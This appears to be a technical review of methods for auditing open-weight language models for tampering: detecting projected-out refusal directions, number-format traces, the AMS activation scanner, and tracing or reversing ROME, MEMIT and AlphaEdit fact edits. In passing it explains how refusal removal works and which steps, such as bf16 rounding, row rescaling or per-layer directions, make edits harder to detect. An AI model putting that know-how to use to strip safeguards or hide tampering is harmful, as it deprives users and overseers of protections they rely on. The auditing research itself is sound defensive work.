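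Some harmless models should fail the test. Before each block reads a vector, GPT-2 and GPT-J subtract the average of its entries, so output along the direction whose entries are all equal has no effect on their answers. TransformerLens, a library for studying the internals of language models, has an option that projects this direction out of every residual writer. This creates a perfect shared empty direction without changing the model's behaviour. Weight decay, a common training setting that pulls weights towards zero, may shrink the same direction in models nobody has edited. An auditor can recognise this case immediately because all the entries of u are equal. Other empty directions need interpreting, for example by decoding u into tokens as in the previous section. A disclosed edit to reduce toxicity can leave the same trace as the removal of refusal.

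If the auditor suspects a particular direction, they can measure the output along it without searching thousands of others, so a weaker dip counts as evidence. But the direction is hard to obtain, because the candidate's own activations may give the wrong one. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) estimated refusal directions in a Llama 3.1 8B model and in a published version of it with the refusal direction projected out. At layer 13, where the original's direction was clearest, the two estimates had a cosine similarity of only 0.55. An estimate from a close relative, such as another fine-tune of the same base model, may be a better guide, though the auditor would need to check how well it transfers.

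### Measured error rates

The origin of the smallest-singular-value check is unclear. Huang and colleagues attribute it to Hurtado, but Hurtado's audit uses the largest singular value of the weight difference and a measurement of activations, both of which require a trusted original. Huang and colleagues' November 2026 comparison may be the first published test of the check.

On 44 public checkpoints, the check gave false alarms on 17 of the 21 harmless models. Its AUROC was 0.472, slightly worse than guessing. With a threshold strict enough to avoid all false alarms, it caught none of the 23 edited models. In a separate trial on 120 edited layers, with edit strengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, it detected none at a false positive rate of 1%.

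Huang and colleagues explain that unedited attention and MLP matrices already contain singular values near zero. The scores of individual models suggest that the shape of the attention matrix has a lot to do with it. The maximum score, 1.0000, went to 17 of the 21 harmless models and to 16 of the 23 edited ones, and most of these models have square attention output matrices. In Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma 2 9B, the attention output matrix is wider than it is tall, and there the check looks better:

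| Model family | Harmless versions | Edited versions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.766 | 0.975, 0.994, 0.994 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.936, 0.936, 0.940 | 0.996 |

Every edited version scores higher than every harmless version of the same model. Eight models are too few to establish an error rate, but the result suggests that comparing a candidate with its unedited relatives is more promising than applying one threshold to every model.

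The audit that Huang and colleagues recommend uses the smallest singular value more cautiously, and it made no errors on the same 44 checkpoints. It divides that value by the median singular value and checks whether the ratio drops from the original model to the candidate. It ignores any matrix whose ratio in the original is 0.001 or less, because that ratio is already too low to show a drop. The audit therefore needs the original, and Huang and colleagues leave a version that doesn't to future work. The stacked test also appears to have no published error rates, so the scores of 0.8 and 0.000003 are predictions for random matrices that still need to be checked on real ones.

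Research on backdoors gives a reason for caution about large models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a multi-year programme by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. In that programme, statistical analysis of weights worked best on smaller models and with a set of reference models for comparison, and it became much less effective on large, complex models. A projection edit leaves a more regular pattern than a backdoor introduced by training, but detecting either one requires separating a small change from the normal variation between models.

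### Partial edits, later training and rounding

A half-strength edit leaves half of the output along r. An edit at α = 1.5 also leaves half, but with the sign reversed, because it subtracts more than the whole component. In the random matrix above, either edit lowers the output along r from 2.39 to 1.20. The weakest direction of the unedited matrix had an output of only 1.11, so the edit hardly stands out. Quantisation and further training also make a removed direction harder to find, because they put some output back along it.

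| What happened to the random matrix | Output along r, compared with the original | Smallest singular value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 1.11 |
| Edit at strength 0.5 or 1.5 | 50% | 0.94 |
| Full edit, then training that changes the weights by 10% | 10% | 0.20 |
| Full edit, stored in four bits | 6% | 0.13 |
| Full edit, stored in FP8 | 2.7% | 0.05 |
| Full edit, stored in bf16 | 0.17% | 0.003 |

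The figure for FP8, an 8-bit format, uses a rounding error of 2.65% of the size of the weights, which Huang and colleagues measured in Qwen3-30B. The four-bit figure uses the cosine similarity of 0.998 that Bin Adil and Aamir found between a model and its quantised copy. Both calculations, like the one for further training, treat the errors as random.

In this idealised matrix, a full edit is still visible after coarse quantisation or moderate training. In a real model, this depends on how weak the weakest directions were before the edit. If an unedited matrix has a few directions at 5% of the typical output, a four-bit copy of an edited one will look normal. Training the model to refuse again is also likely to add output along r, and would then restore the missing output much faster than general training of the same size.

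Stacking helps with partial edits. An edit of strength 0.5 to every writer halves the output along r. The score uses squared output, so r scores about 0.25, well below the 0.8 expected of the weakest direction in random writers. Much weaker interventions can still matter, however. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) removed only part of the refusal direction, with strengths of at most 0.3, and looked for the smallest strength that made a model answer at least three of ten harmful prompts. It changed the activations at every layer, not the weights, so the strengths don't translate directly into values of α. It also estimated a separate direction for each layer. A weight edit with a different direction in each layer would leave no single direction for the stacked test to find, so the auditor would have to examine each layer separately.

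An editor may also remove several directions at once. Removing k directions leaves k very low scores instead of one, so the auditor should look for a gap anywhere among the lowest few scores.

### Narrow matrices and mixture-of-experts models

A matrix with fewer columns than rows can't produce outputs in every direction, so it has empty directions before anyone edits it. This is normal in many mixture-of-experts models, which replace each layer's MLP with several smaller ones, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the residual stream has 2,048 dimensions and each expert's down-projection matrix has 768 columns, so every expert has at least 1,280 empty directions. A projection edit normally leaves the rank of such a matrix at 768, so the smallest of its 768 singular values needn't fall to zero. Some dense models have narrow matrices too, such as Mistral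 Nemo's attention output matrix, which has 5,120 rows and 4,096 columns.

Stacking solves this problem as well. The 128 experts in one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B have 98,304 columns in total, far more than the 2,048 needed to cover the residual stream. Different experts would normally have different empty directions, but an edit gives them one in common. When Yamaguchi and colleagues edited GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI, they projected the same direction out of each expert's matrix separately, a pattern that stacking should reveal.

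### Rescaled rows and normalisation layers

Rescaling the rows to their original lengths, as some editors do, can't bring back the lost rank, but it moves the empty direction. If D is the diagonal matrix that holds the scaling factors, then

(D⁻¹r)ᵀ(DW′) = rᵀW′ = 0

so the rescaled matrix has its empty direction along D⁻¹r instead of r.

In the small example, the edited matrix has rows (0, −2.4) and (0, 1.8). The original rows had lengths 3 and about 6.4, and rescaling the edited rows to those lengths gives (0, −3) and about (0, 6.4). One singular value is still zero, but the empty direction has moved from (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.91, 0.42).

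A two-row matrix again exaggerates the effect. If r is spread evenly over 4,096 rows, each row loses about 0.012% of its length in the edit, and restoring that length moves the empty direction by less than bf16 rounding does. A refusal direction concentrated in a few rows would move further, and by a different amount in each matrix, so the stacked test would no longer find one perfectly empty direction. The smallest singular value of each wide matrix would still be close to zero, though. Rescaling the columns doesn't move the empty direction, because it changes only the inputs.

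The design of the model can cause a similar mismatch. In Gemma 2, a normalisation layer sits between each residual writer and the residual stream and multiplies every entry of the output by a learned factor. According to *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, the publisher of an edited Gemma 2 9B noted that, because of these layers, projecting r out of the weights did not have the same effect as removing it while the model ran. An auditor of such a model should run the stacked test both on the matrices as stored and after multiplying their rows by the learned factors. The shared empty direction will be in the stored matrices if the editor projected the same r out of each one, and in the rescaled matrices if the editor allowed for the normalisation.

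### Traces in the number format

A file can also show how somebody computed its weights. Many developers release models in bf16, and when software converts such a model to 32 bits per weight, the 16 added low-order bits are all zero. If someone then changes a matrix with 32-bit arithmetic and saves the result without rounding, only the changed weights have nonzero values in those bits.

Aluguvelly (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming for Vision-Language Model Repair*, tested how much this gives away. The study planted faults in two small models that answer questions about images, SmolVLM-256M and LFM2-VL-450M, and gave the damaged copies to a coding agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The agent could read every weight and test a limited number of repairs, but it had neither the original nor any hint of where the faults were. The main condition combined three faults:

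- Aluguvelly multiplied a quarter of the rows in the projector, the matrix that connects the vision part to the language part, by constant factors.
- In the vision part, random noise went into 1% of the weights of one matrix.
- In the language part, some rows of one matrix had their signs reversed.

The agent noticed the low-order bits without being told about them. It used them to locate the rescaled rows, worked out the factor for each row and divided it out. In 13 of 14 sessions, it restored every rescaled weight to its exact original value. It never corrected the reversed signs, which leave no trace in the low-order bits because changing a sign needs no rounding.

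Aluguvelly then rounded the damaged weights back to 16 bits. The faults remained, and both models answered every test question the same way as before the rounding, but the agent's success mostly disappeared.

| Model and copy | Accuracy with the faults | After the agent's repair | Accuracy of the undamaged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM, unrounded | 38.5% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| SmolVLM, rounded | 38.5% | 38.8% | 83.3% |
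| LFM2-VL, unrounded | 55.5% | 72.5% | 75.0% |
| LFM2-VL, rounded | 53.8% | 57.5% | 75.0% |

On the rounded SmolVLM copies, five of six sessions found no edit. On LFM2-VL, where the rescaling factors were as large as 5.15, four of six sessions still found rescaled rows by their unusual size, but none found the noise.

A further experiment confirmed that the low-order bits guided the agent. Starting from the rounded copies, Aluguvelly moved each damaged weight by the smallest step a 32-bit number allows, which changed none of the models' test answers. In all four sessions with these marks, the agent edited only damaged weights. When the marks were on healthy SmolVLM weights instead, it edited no damaged weights. Low-order bits could mislead an auditor in the same way, since they show only which weights someone computed at higher precision.

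A fixed script can read this trace without an AI agent. One that looked for factors in the low-order bits recovered 40.6 of the agent's 45.3 points of improvement on SmolVLM, and it made no changes to the undamaged and rounded copies.

### Gaps among the stored values

Rounding removes the low-order bits, but rescaling leaves another trace. If you multiply the whole numbers by 1.6 and round the results, you get 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10 and so on, but never 4, 7 or 9. The same thing happens to weights in bf16. Apart from its sign and a power of two, each weight has one of 128 possible fractions. Multiplying a row by a factor g between 1 and 2 spreads some of these fractions apart and pushes others together, which leaves about

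128(2 − g)(g − 1) / g

of them unused. For g = 1.65, that is 18 of the 128. The maximum is 22, at g = √2, and a power of two leaves no gaps because it doesn't change the fractions.

Aluguvelly found no gaps in any row of the public SmolVLM projector. On six rounded, damaged copies, comparing each row's fractions with those of a typical row separated the rescaled rows from the others with an AUROC of 0.992 or higher. Row length worked equally well. The agent rarely checked either on SmolVLM. Adding a one-sentence hint to the prompt, which suggested comparing the fractions across rows, raised its average improvement from zero to 19.7 points, compared with 0.7 for a similar hint about sign bits. Aluguvelly knew what the fault was when writing the useful hint. That hint also made the agent more likely to edit undamaged models. Given the undamaged versions of the same six models, it edited all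 six with the hint and two without it.

The study tested rescaling, noise, sign reversals and swapped rows or columns, but not projection edits. The two kinds of trace probably don't transfer equally well to projection edits. Gaps appear only when a whole row is multiplied by the same factor. A projection edit changes each entry of a row by a different amount, and Aluguvelly reports that comparing fractions did no better than chance at detecting a rank-one update of the same size. Restoring the row lengths afterwards does multiply each row by a single factor, but for a typical factor of 1.00012 the formula gives only about 0.015 unused fractions, so in practice an auditor would find no gaps.

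The low-order bits should be more useful, because they depend on the precision of the arithmetic rather than the kind of edit. Suppose someone edits the 64 residual writers of a Llama-type bf16 model in 32-bit arithmetic and saves the result in 32 bits. Nearly every entry in those matrices will have nonzero low-order bits, while in the other 160 large matrices those bits will all be zero. An auditor without the original can then tell which matrices changed. However, a merged adapter can produce the same pattern, and a model trained and released in 32 bits has nonzero low-order bits everywhere.

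Saving the edited model in bf16 removes the trace completely, and Huang and colleagues kept the original number format in all their edited models. Saving in fp16, the other common 16-bit format, removes only part of it. Fp16 stores three more fraction bits per weight than bf16. If an unmodified bf16 model is converted to fp16, these extra bits are zero for all but the smallest weights. In an edited matrix, all three should be zero for only about one entry in eight.

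## Finding edited facts from the weights

A fact edit leaves no empty direction to look for. An auditor who suspects one wants to know whether anyone edited a matrix, which fact changed, and what the model answered before. A method that helps with one of these questions may not help with the others. For example, several methods restore old answers without revealing which fact changed.

### Checking a list of suspected facts

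The earliest method tests one suspected fact at a time. In *Has this Fact been Edited?*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ask the model about the fact, then give a small classifier the last layer's vector at the end of the question and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. Closed-form edits make a model unusually confident in the new answer, which helps the classifier recognise edited facts.

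They edited GPT2-XL and GPT-J with ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN. The last two use a second network trained to compute the weight change. For each method, they trained a classifier on only 63 edited and 63 unedited facts. They report F1 scores of 91–98% for ROME, 74–89% for MEMIT, 62–76% for MALMEN and 54–81% for MEND. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flagged facts that really are edited. On models without any edits, the same procedure scored 46–50%, about what guessing would give.

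The auditor can train the classifier without knowing of any edits in the candidate. Classifiers trained on edits to the original GPT2-XL and GPT-J worked about as well on edits to instruction-tuned versions of those models. For ROME edits to GPT2-XL, F1 was 95% on the instruction-tuned version and 96.6% on the original. But the auditor needs to know which editing method to train for. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes training a similar classifier and reports that such detectors don't generalise well to unfamiliar editing methods.

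A bigger limitation is that the auditor needs a list of suspected facts. In the best case, ROME edits to GPT-J, the published figures imply a false positive rate of about 1.4%, assuming that half the test facts were edited. An auditor who checked 10,000 facts to find one edit would get about 140 false alarms. For MEMIT edits to GPT2-XL on the same dataset, the implied rate is about 20%, or about 2,000 false alarms. The edited fact may also be missing from the list.

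### Was any matrix edited?

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, the same four researchers look for the edit in the weights without using the list. They used ROME to edit copies of GPT2-XL, GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, changing one fact in each copy. Most of the facts came from CounterFact, a collection of false statements that Meng and colleagues published with ROME. One CounterFact edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English.

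Their simplest test averages the cosine similarity of every pair of rows in a matrix. In an ordinary matrix, this average is close to zero. A ROME edit adds a rank-one matrix uvᵀ, whose rows are all multiples of vᵀ, so it moves all the rows along one line. The sign of each entry in u determines which way the corresponding row moves along that line.

The edit raises the average similarity between rows less when the added vectors have mixed signs. Suppose the rows have length 1 and an average similarity of zero, and the edit adds a vector of length 0.1 to each. If all the added vectors point the same way, every pair of rows gains about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 in similarity. If 80% point one way and 20% the opposite way, 68% of the pairs gain 0.01 and 32% lose 0.01, so the average rises by only 0.0036. With an even split, the gains and losses cancel.

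In GPT2-XL and GPT-J, more than 80% of the rows in the update pointed the same way. Row similarity in the edited matrix rose from 0.00009 to between 0.006 and 0.018 in GPT2-XL, depending on the type of fact, and from 0.0002 to between 0.0016 and 0.0053 in GPT-J. Unedited matrices in other layers had much lower values, so the edited matrix stood out even without the original. In Llama 3 8B, about half the rows pointed each way and the similarity stayed near zero. An auditor can't tell in advance which pattern a new model will show, but can make a few trial edits and count the rows of each update that point each way.

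Another test uses singular value decomposition to split the edited matrix into rank-one terms. An edit has to produce a strong output to make the model give the new answer, so Youssef and colleagues expected to find it among the terms with the largest singular values. In GPT2-XL, the largest term nearly matched the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 between its rows and those of the update. The similarity was 0.77 in GPT-J. In Llama 3 8B, it was only 0.20 for the largest term and between 0.25 and 0.37 for the next three, so the edit was spread over several terms.

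The auditor can therefore delete the k largest terms, which compression would keep, and check how the model's output changes. Youssef and colleagues had the model continue 100 unrelated Wikipedia passages by five tokens each, once for every k from 0 to 15, and counted the distinct continuations among the 16 runs. GPT-J averaged 2.46 distinct continuations per passage with an edited matrix and 1.37 with the original. Llama 3 8B averaged 1.84 and 1.36.

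This test works on Llama 3, where row similarity fails, but the gap is small. The reported values are averages over many edits, so they don't show how often a threshold would misclassify a single matrix. Youssef and colleagues compared edited matrices only with unedited ones, but a merged adapter can also add a strong low-rank term and might raise the count in the same way.

### Which fact was changed?

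To find out what an edit was about, Youssef and colleagues developed EditScope, which trains part of the model to read the new answer out of the edited matrix. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make several hundred copies of the matrix, each with a different known edit.
2. Choose five new tokens with random vectors, and use them as the input every time.
3. Put each edited matrix into the model in turn, and train one layer so that the model responds to the five tokens with that edit's new answer. The edited matrix itself stays fixed.
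4. Put the suspect matrix into the trained model and read the response.

Since the input never changes, the model can get the answer only from the matrix. Youssef and colleagues trained the model on 600 edited matrices covering 20 types of fact, such as birthplace or employer. They then tested it on other edits of the same types and on 11 new types. EditScope worked best when they trained the layer that contained the edit or an earlier one, probably because those layers can learn to turn the five tokens into inputs that get the answer from the matrix.

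| Model | Correct answers, familiar types of fact | Correct answers, new types of fact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 87.5% |

These figures assume that the auditor already knows which matrix to examine and has example edits made with the same method on the same model. The second assumption is awkward because Youssef and colleagues made their examples by editing the original matrix, and an auditor who had that matrix could simply subtract it from the candidate. Without the original, the auditor would have to add example edits either to the suspect matrix, on top of the edit they are looking for, or to a close relative of the model. The experiments cover neither case. EditScope also gives an answer for any matrix it receives, even an unedited one.

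If EditScope returns "Paris" as the new answer, the edit could be about a birthplace, a company's headquarters or anything else in Paris. Youssef and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier to recognise the type of fact from a compressed version of the edited matrix. With 30 types to choose from, it was right 65% of the time for GPT2-XL, 57% for GPT-J and 27% for Llama 3 8B, against about 4% for guessing. Neither EditScope nor the classifier identifies the subject of the edited fact.

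An auditor who has the original can find the subject too. The ROME formula from the first section gives the weight difference as ΔW = Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where k\* is the subject's key and C is estimated from ordinary text. Multiplying by C cancels the inverse:

ΔW C = Λk\*ᵀ

For a single edit, every row of ΔW C is a multiple of the subject's key. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends this to batches of edits. The rank of ΔW gives the number of edited facts, though in a rounded file the auditor would count the singular values that stand out above the rounding error. The rows of ΔW C lie in the span of the edited subjects' keys. To test a name, the auditor runs it through the original model in a neutral sentence and measures how much of its key lies in that span.

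For batches of 10 to 100 edits on GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, this method found 93–100% of the edited subjects, whether the edits were made with MEMIT or AlphaEdit. For MEMIT edits, estimating C from 100 text samples worked about as well as using 100,000.

To recover the rest of the fact, Sun and colleagues look for the question that the edited model answers with much more certainty than the original does. For MEMIT edits to CounterFact facts, the right wording was among the top 20 candidates 94–99% of the time and ranked first 35–57% of the time. The auditor has to supply lists of possible names and wordings that include the right ones. An editor who expects this analysis can also make it less reliable.

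### Can the old answer be restored?

Deleting the largest singular terms should remove the edit, and the old answer may then return. To test this, Youssef and colleagues edited 310 facts with ROME, one at a time, and compared each repaired model's next token with the original model's.

| Model | Restored with k = 1 | Restored with k = 5 | Best result | New answer still given at that k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
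| GPT2-XL | 87.1% | 91.3% | 94.5% (k = 11) | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 77.4% | 80.0% (k = 14) | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 66.8% | 80.0% (k = 15) | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.9% | 56.8% | 62.9% (k = 13) | 26.1% |

The table is consistent with the earlier comparison of the largest terms with the edit. In GPT2-XL, the largest term is nearly identical to the edit, so deleting it is usually enough. In Llama 3 8B, the edit is spread over several terms, so the auditor has to delete more of them.

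An auditor without the original model can't know which k gives the best result, but this hardly matters for ROME. Using k = 15 for every model would have given results at most 1.3 percentage points below the best. On six standard language benchmarks, Llama 3 8B did as well after the repair with k = 15 as before it.

The method removes new answers more reliably than it restores old ones. After an edit placed the Greek army's headquarters in Glasgow, the repaired GPT2-XL again answered "Athens, Greece". But after an edit about the American football player Tim Tebow, the repaired Llama 3 8B named the New York Jets, while the original had named the New York Mets. Qwen2.5 7B still credited the BMW 5 Series to Nissan after the repair. An auditor who doesn't know the old answer can't tell these outcomes apart, so the repaired model's answer is only a clue to what the original model would have given.

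Deleting the largest terms also removes harmless edits, such as a distributor's legitimate updates to facts. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method intended to reverse only selected edits. It learns how much to shrink each entry of the singular vectors with the largest singular values, using the model with the largest terms deleted as a guide to the old answers.

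In one test, researchers made 100 ROME edits to GPT2-XL and reversed 50 of them. The model's next token then matched the original model's for 96% of the reversed facts and the edited model's for 74% of the other 50. Deleting the largest terms instead left only 21% of the other 50 unchanged. With AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B, selective reversal scored 50% and 57% on the same two measures. The method works without the original model, but someone has to identify the unwanted edits first.

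### How the methods carry over to MEND, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

Youssef and colleagues repeated both experiments with three other editing methods, each of which changes five or six matrices. The table gives EditScope's accuracy on familiar types of fact and the best result from deleting singular terms.

| Editing method and model | EditScope finds the new answer | Deletion restores the old answer |
|---|---|---|
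| MEND, GPT2-XL | 99.5% | 74.4% (k = 1) |
| MEND, GPT-J | 99.7% | 71.0% (k = 1) |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 54.9% (k = 33) |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 66.2% | 74.8% (k = 54) |
| AlphaEdit, GPT2-XL | 1.9% | 81% (k = 475) |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 2.8% | 64% (k = 2,162) |

EditScope also works well on MEND edits. Deletion works too, but it depends heavily on k, the number of terms deleted. In GPT-J, deleting two terms instead of one lowered the share of restored answers from 71% to 11%. With MEMIT, the results vary by model, and tracing works better on the model where restoration works worse. MEMIT edits are also harder to reverse when many are made at once. After 1,000 simultaneous edits, the best restoration rate was 47% for Qwen2.5 7B and 67% for Mistral 7B.

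EditScope fails almost completely on AlphaEdit edits. It relies on the new answer being very prominent in the matrix, as it is after a ROME edit. Youssef and colleagues believe that restricting the edit to unused input directions, as AlphaEdit does, makes it less prominent, so it no longer appears among the largest singular terms. They also note that AlphaEdit avoids overfitting to the new answer.

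The restoration results fit this explanation, since the auditor has to delete far more terms to remove the edit. The best results came from deleting about 30% of the 1,600 terms in each edited MLP down-projection matrix in GPT2-XL, and about 53% of the 4,096 in Llama 3 8B. Deletion on this scale no longer locates the edit, and the old answers may partly come from other layers that can still recall the fact. It may also damage the model in other ways. The benchmark check covered only ROME edits with 15 terms deleted, so it can't rule out damage from deleting 2,162.

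AlphaEdit is therefore an exception when tracing edits without the original weights. With the original weights, Sun and colleagues identified the subjects of AlphaEdit edits as reliably as those of MEMIT edits, because their method examines the weight difference, which contains the edit without the rest of the matrix.

### One mask for many edits

ROME and MEMIT compute a different weight change for each fact, but their edits seem to depend on many of the same weights. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a mask that sets some entries of an edited matrix to zero, and used the same mask for thousands of different edits. They trained it to make the old answer more likely than the new one while zeroing few weights and keeping the model's behaviour close to the original's.

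The researchers tested the masks on edits not used in training, in GPT2-XL, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. After the mask deleted 4.5–15.3% of the weights in one edited matrix, the models gave the old answer a higher probability than the edited one for 68–82% of the ROME edits and 70–78% of the MEMIT edits. By a stricter measure, the model's top prediction matched the original model's for 60–78% of the edits.

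Because a mask trained on some edits also reverses others, Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits share a mechanism, which they call overattention. The edited matrix writes an unusually strong signal into the residual stream. Attention blocks in later layers respond to this signal so strongly that it outweighs the old answer, although the later MLPs still process the original fact much as before. In GPT2-XL, a ROME edit made the edited layer's contribution to the answer about 35 times larger than normal. The mask removed both the strong signal and the extra attention.

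They also tried to make new ROME edits with the mask active, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They take this as evidence that edits need the shared mechanism, though more than a third of the edits still succeeded without the masked weights.

On this account, the edits suppress the old fact without erasing it, which would explain why so many methods can recover it. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) supports the view that edits are shallow. It tested nine editing methods, and all of them failed completely when the questions contained a simple negation.

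The mask is more useful to an auditor as a clue than as a test, because training it requires known edits and the original model, and an auditor who has the original can usually just subtract its weights from the released ones. Holmov and colleagues suggest that a shared mechanism could give edited models a common signature that a classifier could learn to recognise, but they did not build one.

### Newer tests

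Two studies from autumn 2026 recover old answers without changing the weights. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) describes a search through different ways of splitting a question into tokens. The search can detect that a fact has been modified and reconstruct the old answer. It needs neither the original model nor any training, but the auditor still has to ask about the right fact. A ROME-style edit depends on the key the model computes for the subject, and an unusual split probably changes that key enough to weaken the edit.

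In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) place 16 trained vectors in front of the question. They trained the vectors on 1,000 edited facts, using the original model's predictions as a guide, and tested them on 1,000 others. With the vectors in place, the edited model's top prediction matched the original's for 80% of the facts on average across GPT2-XL, GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and five editing methods. Holmov and colleagues' masks averaged 73% in the same comparison.

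The trained vectors also restored 80–85% of the facts edited with AlphaEdit, and the masks restored 71–78%. Vectors trained on one editing method worked on others 74–83% of the time, so not knowing which method was used hinders an auditor less than it does with the earlier classifiers.

The vectors seem to work partly by changing the subject's key. In models edited with MEMIT, they reduced the size of the edit's output by 64–87%. But the reduction was similar for facts that the vectors failed to restore, so it can't be the whole explanation. The vectors also raised the average share of correct answers in unedited models from 36% to 55%. An auditor therefore can't treat a changed answer as evidence of an edit, because the vectors may have helped the model recall something it usually gets wrong. The masks mostly made unedited models' answers slightly or much worse.

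All these experiments used small models that are old by 2026 standards. GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion weights, was released in 2019, GPT-J in 2021, and Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B in 2024. Even the studies from September and November 2026 tested no model with more than 8 billion weights. The results also show no consistent trend to extrapolate from. Row similarity and deletion of the largest terms worked best on GPT2-XL, but the trained vectors worked best on Llama 3 8B. For a larger or newer model, an auditor would have to plant known edits in a clean copy, or in a close relative if no clean copy is available, and measure how many each test finds.

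## Testing whether refusal has been removed

Researchers know more about detecting the loss of refusal than about detecting any other closed-form edit, mainly because examples are easy to find. In 2024, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* showed that projecting one direction out of a model's weights can stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and people soon began uploading models edited this way. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the AI security company 10a Labs, counts 3,471 models that people published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026 after removing their safety behaviour. People published an average of about 89 a month until November 2025, when a tool named Heretic reduced the edit to a single command, and about 338 a month afterwards. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*,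 reports that the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026.

These counts include models that people fine-tuned or merged to stop them refusing, so only some contain a closed-form edit. The 10a Labs survey also relied largely on keyword searches, which find models whose uploaders say they removed refusal. Tests developed on such models should work equally well on undisclosed copies of them, because removing a label doesn't change the weights. The tests may work less well on an edit designed to be hard to find. The survey found 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 for each original, so the file an auditor receives will often be quantised.

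### What activations add

A weight comparison can show that someone removed a direction r from 64 matrices, but not what the model used r for. To find out, the auditor can run harmful and harmless requests through the model and record the residual stream. If a complete projection edit has removed refusal, the activations for the two groups of requests no longer differ along the refusal direction.

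*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that models represent the harmfulness of a request and the decision to refuse it along separate directions. Pushing a model along the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing its internal estimate of harmfulness, and fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely affected that estimate. A test that looks for any difference in how a model represents harmful and harmless requests can therefore give a normal result for a model that refuses nothing.

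### AMS

Glen Messenger's *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* describes the Activation-based Model Scanner (AMS), which measures how far apart the two groups lie. AMS uses 16 pairs of prompts for each of three contrasts: harmful versus harmless content, attempts to override a model's instructions versus ordinary instructions, and requests a model should refuse versus ones it should accept. The prompts in each pair are worded similarly so that the contrast depends less on style or topic. For example, one prompt asks how to build an explosive device at home, and its counterpart asks how to build a birdhouse at home.

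For each contrast, AMS takes the residual vector at the last token of every prompt, from a layer 40–80% of the way through the model. It subtracts the average harmless vector from the average harmful one to get a direction, then scores each prompt by how far its vector extends along that direction. The separation is

(average harmful score − average harmless score) / pooled standard deviation

If three harmful prompts score 7, 9 and 11 and three harmless ones score 1, 3 and 5, the averages are 9 and 3, the standard deviation within each group is 2, and the separation is 3. AMS tries every layer in the range and keeps the one with the largest separation.

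The scanner has two modes:

- **Absolute mode** needs no other model. It passes a candidate if the separation is above 3.5 for all three contrasts, gives a warning if the lowest is between 2.0 and 3.5, and rates the candidate critical if it is below 2.0.
- **Baseline mode** compares the candidate with measurements of a clean copy. The candidate's direction must have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the clean model's, and its separation must differ by less than 20%.

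The stored measurements take up about 50 KB per model, so an auditor can use baseline mode without the original weights, provided they trust whoever measured the clean copy. A scan takes 10–40 seconds on a data-centre graphics card.

Messenger tested 14 models: seven instruct models, two base models, two instruct models with the refusal direction edited out, and three uncensored fine-tunes. Each model also received 20 harmful requests. The table gives the separation on the harmful-content contrast for eight of the models.

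| Model | Separation | 95% interval | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 5.67 | 4.03–10.30 | 57% |
| The same model with refusal edited out | 3.33 | 1.82–5.27 | 93% |
| DarkIdol, a fine-tune of the same model | 5.45 | 2.36–6.08 | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 0.69 | 0.76–2.70 | 75% |
| Dolphin 2.9.4, an uncensored fine-tune | 1.38 | 0.46–2.39 | 82% |
| Gemma 2 9B instruct | 4.66 | 2.91–7.21 | 5% |
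| The same model with refusal edited out | 4.54 | 2.53–6.61 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 1.39 | 0.95–2.74 | 95% |

The compliance figures depend on a search for refusal phrases in the first 250 characters of each answer, which may partly explain why the unedited Llama scored as high as 57%. Across all 14 models, compliance tended to be higher where separation was lower, with a correlation of −0.55. When Messenger compared only the rankings, the relationship was not statistically significant.

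To estimate how well AMS would classify a new model, Messenger left out each of the 14 models in turn, set the thresholds using the other 13, and classified the one left out. AMS classified 10 of the 14 correctly (71%). One of the four errors hardly matters, because AMS rated the edited Llama critical when its label warranted only a warning. Two are serious, because the edited Gemma and DarkIdol passed even though they complied with almost every harmful request.

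The remaining error was on the Mistral model, which AMS rated critical. Messenger treats this rating as correct because the model complied with 95% of the harmful requests. That is fair if the aim is to judge safety, but an auditor looking for tampering would call it a false alarm, because this was Mistral's own release and nobody had removed anything from it. Absolute mode can't distinguish a model that has lost its refusal behaviour from one that never had much.

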